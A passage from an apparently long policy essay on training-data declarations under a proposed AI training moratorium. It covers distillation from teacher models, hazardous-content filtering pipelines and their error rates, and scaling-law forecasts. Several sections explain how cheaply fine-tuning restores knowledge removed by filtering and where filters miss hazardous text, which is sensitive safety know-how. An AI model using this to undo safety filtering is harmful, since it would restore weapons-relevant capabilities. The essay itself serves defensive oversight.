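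The teacher's compute will often be unknown, since companies rarely publish it for closed models. A reviewer could treat "unknown" as above the ceiling unless the teacher's developer says otherwise. The field should also cover the teacher's own teachers where the applicant knows them. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot hold for that version of Kimi, some of what Inkling learned may have come from Claude, and an entry naming only Kimi would not show this.

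Developers would have more reason to lie in the teacher field than anywhere else on the form. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that sanctions are possible against Chinese firms whose covert, industrial-scale distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. The authority would share the details with Washington, so a Chinese developer that named Claude as its teacher could be giving the US government evidence against itself. The authority would get more accurate answers if the agreement barred governments from using this field for sanctions or commercial claims, though the United States might not accept that rule.

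## Declaring how hazardous content was filtered

A developer can fully declare its sources, subject mix and teacher models without revealing what it removed from the data. For an exempted run, the most important removals are of hazardous content, such as text that would help someone build a biological weapon. The EU's form covers only the removal of illegal content, so the authority overseeing a moratorium would have to design this part of the declaration itself.

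### How a filter works

Developers usually filter in four steps. They define what to exclude, run a screen that takes little compute over every document, use a classifier to judge the documents it flags, and have people read samples of the result. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the fullest public account of such a pipeline in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of them work at EleutherAI, an open research group, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They wanted to train a model that lacked certain dual-use biology knowledge, which can serve both medicine and weapons. In place of the dangerous material, they used neighbouring topics that are harmless in themselves. This let them be fairly open about their data and results, according to EleutherAI's blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*.

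O'Brien and colleagues based their definition of hazardous content on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge close to biological weapons. As examples of what to remove and what to keep, they used 24,453 scientific papers on the subjects to exclude and 66,360 on general biology, which the test's makers had collected. They acknowledge that this spared them the hardest part of a real developer's job, which is deciding where useful biology ends and dangerous biology begins. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, used a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

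The low-compute screen in *Deep Ignorance* was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a large language model had extracted from the papers. Software searched all 410 million documents of the main pre-training stage for these terms. About 92% contained fewer than two and passed without further checks.

A page about ordinary hospital care can easily contain two of the terms, so the team also fine-tuned a small language model on about 198,000 labelled examples to judge the flagged documents. This classifier estimates the probability that a document belongs to the excluded subject, and the developer chooses a threshold and removes documents that score above it. Building and running the whole filter took 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train the main model, which is too little to be a good reason not to filter.

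Human checks are the least thorough step. Chen and colleagues read samples of what their classifier had flagged and found that the documents matched the material they wanted to remove. This tests precision, the share of removed text that is hazardous. It doesn't test recall, the share of hazardous text that was removed, because people who read only the removed documents never see the hazardous ones that the classifier missed.

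### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1 billion documents, of which 100,000 (1 in 10,000) are hazardous. Its filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the rest. The filter therefore removes 95,000 hazardous documents and leaves 5,000. It also removes about 10 million harmless ones, so under 1% of the documents it removes are hazardous.

A developer could truthfully call a filter 99% accurate if it sorts 99% of all documents correctly. But if 0.01% of documents are hazardous, a filter that removed nothing would be 99.99% accurate.

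The table compares it with two other filters on the same data. The strict one catches 99% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 5% of the rest. The narrow one catches 70% and wrongly removes 0.01%.

| | Example filter | Strict filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 95,000 | 99,000 | 70,000 |
| Hazardous documents left | 5,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 10 million | 50 million | 100,000 |
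| Recall | 95% | 99% | 70% |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.2% | 41% |

All three developers could write "we filtered out hazardous content", so readers learn little from the statement without the filter's recall, its precision and the amount of hazardous content left. The narrow filter has by far the best precision but leaves 30 times as much hazardous text as the strict one. Recall alone isn't enough either, because the amount left also depends on how common hazardous documents were before filtering. If 1 document in 1,000 were hazardous instead of 1 in 10,000, the example filter would still have a recall of 95%, but it would leave 50,000 hazardous documents instead of 5,000.

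A developer can also report the recall of one step as if it were the recall of the whole filter. If the blocklist catches 98% of the hazardous documents and the classifier then confirms 95% of those, the whole filter catches about 93%.

A filter's measured recall and precision both depend heavily on the documents used to test it. O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on about 30,000 labelled documents and measured 98% recall and 44% precision. More than a third of those documents were on the excluded subject, a far higher share than on the web. In the real training data, the blocklist flagged 8.42% of all documents, and the classifier, at its most lenient setting, confirmed only 0.94% of all documents. If the classifier made no mistakes on the flagged documents, the blocklist's precision on the real data was about 11%.

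The test behind the 98% figure also could not show whether the blocklist misses web pages that explain hazardous content in everyday words, without the technical terms. All the web pages in the test came from documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The other documents were scientific papers, or versions of papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams.

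Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless ones, and tested several classifiers on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, working from the written rules, did best, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on all the data, so the team tried using it as a second step after the small one. Surprisingly, models trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on questions about weapons than models trained with no filter. The small classifier worked when used alone. The team suspects the two-step filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. A reviewer should therefore ask for error rates measured on the developer's own training data, and discount any others.

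### What developers disclose now

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pre-training data, but that none had given precise details of what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they judged the result.

The documents from 2026 are not much better. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic mentions cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification", but doesn't say which subjects it filtered. The two products are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. These safeguards suggest that the model has knowledge that could be misused, which a reader could not learn from the sentence on filtering.

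*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another language model, is more candid about the limits of the filtering. It reports that the developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to the future. A reviewer could at least tell from this that nobody had screened the data specifically for weapons-related knowledge.

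Leaving out training tasks can matter as much as removing documents. In *Claude Opus 5*, a newsletter commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model is weaker at cyber attacks and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If he is right, this choice shaped the model's most sensitive abilities, but the EU summary for Opus 5 doesn't mention it. The form has no question about omitted training, and Anthropic entered "Not applicable" in the optional box for other information on data processing. The developer of an exempted run should state which reinforcement learning tasks it left out, as well as which documents.

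### What filtering does to a model

The experiments provide stronger support for filtering than the disclosures do. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filter. The last 50 billion tokens came from a late training stage rich in scientific text. They tested the models for the excluded knowledge with WMDP-Bio, after removing the 32% of questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version that doesn't show the model the options and instead compares the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. Guessing gives a score of 25% on both versions.

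| Filter | Excluded subject, options shown | Excluded subject, no options | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist alone, then blocklist and classifier in the late stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Without answer options, the filtered models did no better or barely better than guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general ability. Nearly all of the rise in the last row comes from one test, in which the model predicts the final word of a passage, so the rise is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

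Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction because it removed a third of the margin above guessing. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 percentage points above guessing, which left little room for a drop. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were too noisy to show whether those scores did.

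Both teams removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, because a harmless document may contain one harmful passage. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Medicine again stood in for hazardous content, since models this small can't do anything truly dangerous. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the input but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

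The largest model trained with token filtering, which replaced tokens with placeholders, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Models trained with either method scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also reduced biology ability less. "We removed 2% of the data" could therefore describe quite different filters, so a developer should state whether it removed documents or tokens.

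Some harm to useful science seems unavoidable where the subjects overlap. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured this harm in a model with about 1 billion parameters, after removing the most medical fifth of its training text. The model's error in predicting correct answers rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general ones. An average over general knowledge would hide the harm to biology, so the authority should ask developers for results on the useful subject nearest to the one they filtered.

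A filtered model can also use material that someone supplies at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the excluded subject, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding a post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text prevented the models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right document could read it without a model. That is a fair argument for a simple question-answering system but a weaker one for a model that can search the web and combine what it finds over many steps, so a declaration should state what tools the model will have.

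### Whether filtering makes a model harder to correct

Some researchers argue that a model needs to have seen bad material to learn to avoid it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports this for toxic language. Without later correction, models pre-trained on more toxic text, up to 20%, produced more of it. But after correction, a model trained with 10% toxic text was less toxic than one trained on clean text.

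O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to tendencies but not to knowledge. A model can be rude without any special information, so removing examples of rudeness mainly leaves it less able to recognise rudeness. But the steps of a laboratory procedure come from a small number of documents, and a model that never saw those documents can't easily work out the steps. This hypothesis fits the results on both sides.

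Rathi and Radford tested the worry by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models also struggled to tell two branches of medicine apart. A developer who removes a broad subject may therefore be able to train the model to refuse the whole subject, but not to refuse one part and discuss another.

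Reviewers should treat the two kinds of removal separately, because a statement that the developer removed "harmful and toxic content" combines a measure that probably works with one that may backfire.

### How cheaply fine-tuning restores the knowledge

Anyone who has a model's weights, the file of its parameters, can train it further on any data, which is the main reason to filter before pre-training instead of teaching the finished model to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore lists curating the training data as a key goal for making openly released models safer.

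O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the excluded subject, over 10,000 steps. They report that filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack costs about $50 in rented chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good text to train on would be the scarce resource, since making the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000.

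Glarou and Jaggi got a much less comforting number. They counted how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model had to train on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered one. They also tested their own method, which they call suppression. Periodically during pre-training, the software takes one training step in reverse on the removed medical documents, changing the parameters so that the model predicts them worse. The table shows the results for their largest model.

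| Method | Rise in error on medical questions | Rise in error on biology questions | Fine-tuning tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

The 0.10 million tokens are a tiny fraction of the roughly 20 billion the model had trained on, and about 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The two attack figures aren't directly comparable, because predicting medical articles is an easier target than answering hard questions, and because medicine is so broad that a filter always leaves traces of it. Still, a claim that a filter is "tamper-resistant" should include the number of tokens used in the attack and what counted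 as recovery.

The unlearned model seemed to have the least hazardous knowledge of the four before fine-tuning, but it regained that knowledge almost as quickly as the model that relied on filtering alone. A test score at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of how long a model will lack the knowledge.

This makes the worked example look worse. At 1,000 tokens each, the 5,000 hazardous documents left in the data would total 5 million tokens, 50 times what it took to undo the document filter. A model probably learns less from text scattered through pre-training than from the same text concentrated at the end, though these experiments didn't measure the difference. But 5 million tokens is too much to ignore.

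A developer that uses suppression removes the hazardous documents from the ordinary data and then trains on some of them in reverse. It could claim to have filtered these documents out, though it has to store them and feed them to the model throughout the run. The form therefore needs a separate line for their tokens.

### Whether the results carry over to larger models

Where these teams published a model's size, it was at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models the leading companies train. Rathi and Radford found that filtering grew more effective with each increase in size, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for protein models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter or from a handful supplied in a prompt. It is unclear whether larger models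 need more extensive filtering, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and models have shown a surprising ability to infer facts from scattered hints in their training data. If a model can infer hazardous knowledge this way, a filter that judges one document at a time will not prevent it.

This objection is weaker for some exempted runs than for others. O'Brien and colleagues report that each of their models took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, which is within the range where the draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval. Their results therefore come from runs of the size a reviewer would routinely handle. The draft's carveouts could also permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 30 times larger. The published experiments give almost no guidance for runs that large, so a reviewer should want tests of the finished model before relying on a filter.

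### A medical exemption that needs biology

Medical exemptions would attract training runs that need some of the text a filter is meant to remove. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* says, "You can't teach a model biology without brushing up against virology". The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flagged any page containing at least two of its terms, which include "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies". Used alone on a collection of medical papers, it would discard a great deal of ordinary medicine. A medical applicant also needs the classifier, along with error rates measured on medical text.

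The amount of hazardous training data a medical model needs depends on its purpose. A model that summarises hospital notes needs data on how doctors treat infections, but not on laboratory methods of altering viruses. A model for vaccine design may need data on the viruses themselves.

Maiwald and colleagues studied something close to this second case. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from words. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins from the data in nested tiers. The widest tier covered all viruses and closely related proteins, while narrower tiers covered only viruses that infect humans or only those of special concern.

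In the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Its performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed, so a developer of cancer drugs could apparently accept the filter with little loss. But most of the drop on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. A developer should report results by group, because the average alone would have falsely reassured a reviewer about those families.

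Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored the lost ability almost completely. For the largest model, this took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about $80 of chip time. Fine-tuning also slightly reduced non-viral performance.

The low price helps honest applicants. A vaccine laboratory wouldn't need an unfiltered general model, because it could add the viral data it needs to a filtered one in a small separate run on a secure site and keep the resulting weights there. But this run would fall far below the 10²² FLOP at which the draft requires approval. Pre-training the largest protein model, at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the rule of thumb, also falls below that threshold. The authority would see neither unless it required a declaration for hazardous data at any scale, and an undeclared run costing $80 would be nearly impossible to detect.

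O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could leave dual-use material out of training and put it in a database that the model consults only for trusted users. This relies on a filtered model's ability to use text it is given, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering. Rathi and Radford propose a filtered model for the public and a full version for approved users, and they find that a developer could train the missing subject back in without starting from scratch.

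An applicant that needs hazardous biology in its training data should still remove hazardous material that the model's purpose doesn't require, such as nuclear or cyber content, and justify what remains, subject by subject. Reviewers shouldn't count a large amount of retained virology against a vaccine developer if the model's purpose explains it and the weights are secure, but they should question the same amount in a model for reading scans.

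### Fields worth asking for, and what to keep confidential

The authority could ask for the following, in addition to the subject mix.

| Field | What the developer would state | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Subjects excluded, and the general test for deciding | Anyone |
| Coverage | Stages, sources and training tasks that the filter covered; whether anyone filtered the starting model's data | Anyone |
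| Method | Each step, whether it removed documents or tokens, and how many it flagged | Anyone |
| Amount removed | Documents and tokens, by subject | Anyone |
| Recall and precision | Figures for the whole filter, with a description of the test documents | The authority |
| Amount left | Estimated hazardous tokens still in the data, as a range | The authority |
| Kept on purpose | Subjects, tokens, reason, and who will have access to the weights | The authority |
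| Use of removed text | Any training on it, including suppression | The authority |
| Effect | Results on the excluded subject and the nearest useful one, before and after fine-tuning | The authority |
| Working materials | Blocklist, full written rules, classifier, names of the worst sources, examples that got through | Inspectors on site |

The coverage field asks about the starting model because a filter on new data does nothing about the text that model saw earlier.

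A developer submits the declaration before training starts, so the results in its effect field would have to come from small pilot models. By the rule of thumb, the 1-billion-parameter models that Glarou and Jaggi trained took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, so it is feasible for a developer to train two models of that size, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, without needing approval. The pilots would show whether the filter works at all, but not how a much larger model would behave.

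The amount of hazardous content left after filtering is the hardest figure to estimate. In the worked example, about 1 document in 200,000 would still be hazardous, so a random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly contain none. The developer therefore has to estimate the amount from the filter's recall. If the example filter's true recall were 90% rather than 95%, twice as much hazardous content would remain.

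The working materials should stay confidential because they would lead a reader to dangerous sources. A list of the websites from which a filter removed the most hazardous text would show people where to find it. Examples that the filter missed are worse to publish, since they are hazardous documents that still circulate in ordinary data. Someone could also run a good classifier over the web and keep what it flags. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but held back the documents they had removed, even though these covered only a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. A developer should also avoid publishing a filtered copy of a public dataset, since anyone with the original could compare the two and recover the removed documents.

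Developers can also use the methods that filter hazardous content to delete historical events or political viewpoints, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment techniques could serve censors. A government could hide such deletions behind a confidential list of "hazardous" terms. Publishing the general definition of hazardous content and the amount removed by subject would let outsiders see if, for example, a filter for weapons-related knowledge had removed a large volume of history or journalism, and ask why.

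The authority would also pass details of the run to Washington and Beijing. Sharing figures such as recall and the amount of hazardous content left carries little risk, because they don't reveal where to find that content. The blocklist, the classifier and the missed examples should stay inside the training facility, where inspectors could examine them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the data would already stay there.

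## What the summary tells a reviewer about capability

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a reviewer decides whether to allow a run before there is a model to test. The reviewer would want to use the declaration to forecast the model's general capability and which skills it will have or lack. Size and token count give a fair idea of general capability, and the subject mix gives a rougher idea of the skills. The hardest claim to support with a document is that the model will lack some skill.

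### What size predicts

Developers forecast a model's general level with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. These formulas predict the loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token of a test text. A lower loss is better. The best known is the Chinchilla law of 2022:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text. The other constants set how quickly the loss falls as the model and the data grow. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) notes that all five constants depend on the training data, the model's design and the training algorithm.

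Suppose that for some dataset E is 1.7, A and B are 400, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 2.03. Doubling the tokens would lower it to 2.00, and ten times as many tokens would lower it to 1.95. The gains shrink but are predictable, so developers trust these formulas enough to plan expensive runs with them.

The example also shows why a reviewer needs the parameter and token counts separately. The 10-billion-parameter run takes 6 × 10²² FLOP by the rule of thumb. A developer could use the same FLOP to train 1 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, for a loss of 2.14, or 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.11. Unbalanced runs like these waste compute, so a FLOP figure alone can make a model look stronger than it will be.

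N and D carry most of the information about the general level of capability because they vary so much. Within the range where Scher and colleagues require approval, two runs can differ in compute by a factor of 100. Reporting size in bands as wide as the EU's loses this information.

A reviewer is interested in abilities, but the law predicts only loss. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits one set of curves for the loss on each test and another that converts this loss into accuracy, and repeats both steps for every dataset it compares. A reviewer with only a declaration has none of these curves. The law also describes pre-training. Later stages can change abilities a great deal while adding almost nothing to D, as the 1,000 worked examples in the s1 experiment did.

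### How far better data moves the result

For years, researchers compared datasets by comparing models that also differed in architecture, compute and training settings, which made it hard to tell how much of a gain came from the data. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) held those other factors constant. They collected 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, let participants choose or filter the text, trained a model on each selection with the same code, and scored the models on 53 tasks.

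One of these tasks is MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on 280 billion tokens each, changing only details of the program that selected high-quality pages. MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44%. Each run took about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, just enough to need approval under the draft agreement, and the forms for all the runs would have listed the same parameters, tokens and FLOP.

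More text still had a larger effect than the choice of filter in that project. A model of the same size, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the team's best dataset, scored 64%. Using nine times as many tokens raised the score about 20 points above the best of the smaller runs, while the choice of filter made a difference of 9 points.

Data mattered more in a newer comparison. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on nine public datasets, again with one recipe. The table shows some results for the largest model size. The average covers 11 tests. CommonsenseQA asks everyday reasoning questions, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.

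| Dataset | Tokens | FLOP | Average | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1 trillion | 1.02 × 10²² | 67% | 52% | 60% | 61% |
| DCLM (from *DataComp-LM*) | 1 trillion | 1.02 × 10²² | 64% | 40% | 47% | 70% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1 trillion | 1.02 × 10²² | 60% | 32% | 23% | 58% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 300 billion | 3.06 × 10²¹ | 57% | 26% | 21% | 56% |
| MixtureVitae | 300 billion | 3.06 × 10²¹ | 56% | 39% | 49% | 49% |

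Tripling the FineWeb-Edu tokens raised the MMLU score by 6 points, while switching to Nemotron-CC-HQ at the same compute raised it by 20. Average scores across benchmarks are much closer together. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that MMLU is unusually sensitive to text written as instructions or step-by-step reasoning, which Nemotron-CC-HQ and MixtureVitae contain a lot of. If so, part of the 20-point gain reflects skill at answering exam-style questions rather than a general advantage.

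Another way to measure data quality is to ask how much compute it saves.

| Better data | Compared with | Compute saved | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 7 billion parameters (Li and colleagues) | Meta's Llama 3 8B, with a similar MMLU score | 6.6 times | The models differ in more than data |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ, 1.7 billion parameters (Nezhurina and colleagues) | Hugging Face's SmolLM2, with a similar average | 11 times | The models differ in more than data |
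| Web text rephrased by a model, 8 billion parameters (*BeyondWeb* (2025)) | The same model on RedPajama, a lightly cleaned web dataset | 7.7 times | The company behind the dataset sells data curation |

None of these figures is a clean measurement, and all three pairs compare a good dataset with a weaker or older one. Still, all three suggest that good data can cut the compute needed by something like a factor of ten. On that basis, a run at 5 × 10²² FLOP could match one at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, though both fall within the approval band. Some of the saving in *BeyondWeb* is also an accounting effect. Another model wrote the rephrased text, and the FLOP it used would probably not count, because the draft agreement defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters.

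Filtering for quality may stop helping at a large enough scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of unfiltered Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, one of which kept only 2.1% of the text. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample once they had passed over it enough times. Even text with its words in random order helped large models, possibly because related words still appeared near each other.

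The projected advantage of unfiltered text at very large scale has little bearing on an exempted run. Mohri and colleagues project that, for the whole 240-trillion-token crawl, training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text from one standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a million times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, and a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important where compute is limited, as it would be under a moratorium, so data quality would matter more then than it does to the largest companies today.

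### What a reviewer can see of data quality

A reviewer can't reliably judge the quality of training data by reading samples. Li and colleagues found that human judgements were of limited value in identifying good training text, and that the best classifier they tried was a simple program that looks at pairs of words. Some choices that matter would not appear on any form, such as the method of extracting text from web pages, which alone changed their main score by at least 2.5 points.

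A reviewer can judge capability better from a dataset's name than from a description of it. If a developer declares 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC-HQ, the reviewer can look up how a reference model trained on that dataset performed. For private data, the authority could have a small model trained on a random sample with a standard recipe and compare its performance with published results. *DataComp-LM* compared ten datasets by training models of different sizes on them. The datasets' scores with 412-million-parameter models had a correlation of 0.838 with their scores at 7 billion parameters, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Training one 412-million-parameter model takes about 26 hours on a single H100 chip. With 2.8-billion-parameter models, the correlation was 0.982, and each training run takes about 740 chip-hours.

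Such pilots can mislead. MixtureVitae replaces much of the usual web text with mathematics, code, reasoning and instructions, including a large synthetic part. In the tests by Nezhurina and colleagues, it ranked near the bottom on the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, but reached the middle group at 1.7 billion. Reviewers would most want to forecast runs with unusual mixes, but small pilots are least reliable for those runs. Running pilots at two sizes would at least show whether the ranking changes with model size.

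### Why last year's comparison goes stale

A reviewer could also forecast a model's capability from earlier models trained with the same FLOP. This works only if the same FLOP still produces about the same capability, and estimates of how fast this changes vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of two to six a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of a factor of six a year. For the most efficient models of their time, its estimate is nine, with a range from 3 to 40.

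The next table shows, for each of these rates, how much compute it would have taken at the start to match the ability of a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling two years later.

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | 10²⁴ FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | The estimate that Scher and colleagues use | 9 × 10²⁴ |
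| 6 times | High end in the safety report; central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 9 times | *Rosetta Stone*, most efficient models | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 40 times | *Rosetta Stone*, top of the range | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

The last figure exceeds the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest pre-training runs so far, so the range is too wide to be useful for a forecast. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate comes from comparing models' abilities with their compute and release dates, so it presumably reflects better data as well as better algorithms.

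The gains are also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 compute levels, to one change, the move from the LSTM to the transformer, the design that language models use now. It also found that gains depend on scale. One widely cited estimate puts the improvement over ten years at 22,000 times, but for models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP it could be as little as 20 times. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore overstate the gains of a small exempted run.

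A moratorium that restricted research might slow all of this, but developers would still know which public datasets were best, and one that had used a mediocre dataset could switch. The authority's best reference would be its own records of recent exempted runs, including declarations in the same categories and test results for the finished models.

### Predicting skills from the mix

A model trained on text that is 30% code will probably program better than one trained on text that is 1% code. Researchers have tried to turn this intuition into formulas, mainly to help developers choose a mix of data. DoReMi, a method that Xie and colleagues published in 2023, trains a small model to find good shares for each source and then uses those shares to train a large one. This is of little help to a reviewer, who already knows the mix and wants to know what the resulting model can do.

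The data mixing laws that Ye and colleagues proposed in 2024 come closer to a forecast. They predict a model's loss on each kind of text from each source's share of the training data (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2026). Researchers fit the formula to short training runs of small models, then use it to predict a larger model's loss when trained on an untried mix. A later version, BiMix, predicts the loss on each source from that source's share and the length of training.

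Shukor and colleagues, from Apple and Sorbonne University, added the mix to the Chinchilla law. In the simpler of their two versions, the mix changes only the floor, E:

floor = E + 1 ÷ (C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + …)

h₁ is the share of the first source, h₂ the share of the second and so on, and each source has its own constants C and γ. A source with a large C lowers the loss a lot. In this version, the best mix is the same for every model size. In the other version, the mix also affects how quickly the loss falls as model size and token count grow, so the best mix depends on compute. According to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of these methods, the second version is more accurate in principle but needs more training runs for a stable fit.

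The team tested their formulas on seven sources, including scientific papers, books, code and web text. With seven sources, the simpler formula has 19 constants and the other has 33. They fitted these constants to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, in 160 combinations of model size and mix, then predicted the loss of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on other mixes. The predictions were off by 0.3% to 0.9% for web text, 1.6% to 2.1% for scientific papers and 1.2% to 2.5% for code, depending on the version.

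Those small errors matter because loss falls slowly as training tokens increase. In the invented example above, the loss is about 2.03, so an error of 2.5% is 0.05, and the developer would have to more than triple the training tokens to lower the loss by that much. An error of this size on code could therefore hide a substantial difference in the compute behind a model's coding ability.

A reviewer could hardly apply these formulas to a declaration, because a declaration gives only the shares and the constants must be fitted to training runs. The runs that Shukor and colleagues used for fitting took 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, about four times as much as the largest model whose loss they predicted. Using that much compute is reasonable for a company planning a run a thousand times larger, but it makes no sense for an authority judging a run in the approval band. The authority could more easily let the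 run start and test a checkpoint.

The sources would also have to match those in the experiment. The constants for "GitHub" don't describe a private code collection, and nobody has fitted any for the subjects a reviewer cares about, such as virology. Each source in the experiment had a share of at least 10%, whereas the subjects that matter most for hazards would usually make up well under 1%. The largest test model took 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the draft agreement's approval threshold. The formulas have also had mixed results when other teams used them. *Chameleon* (2025), which presents a rival method, compared the two on a 684-million-parameter model. The mix from the data mixing laws did better on scientific papers and code, and worse on books and web text. The laws' developers had chosen that mix for a different dataset, so the comparison was not quite fair to it.

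### Why repeated text changes the forecast

A share can also mislead because it doesn't show how often the developer repeated the text. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a large web dataset with a small, good one, either 117 million tokens of the best Wikipedia articles or 120 million tokens of abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. They looked for the mix that gave the lowest loss on text like the small dataset's.

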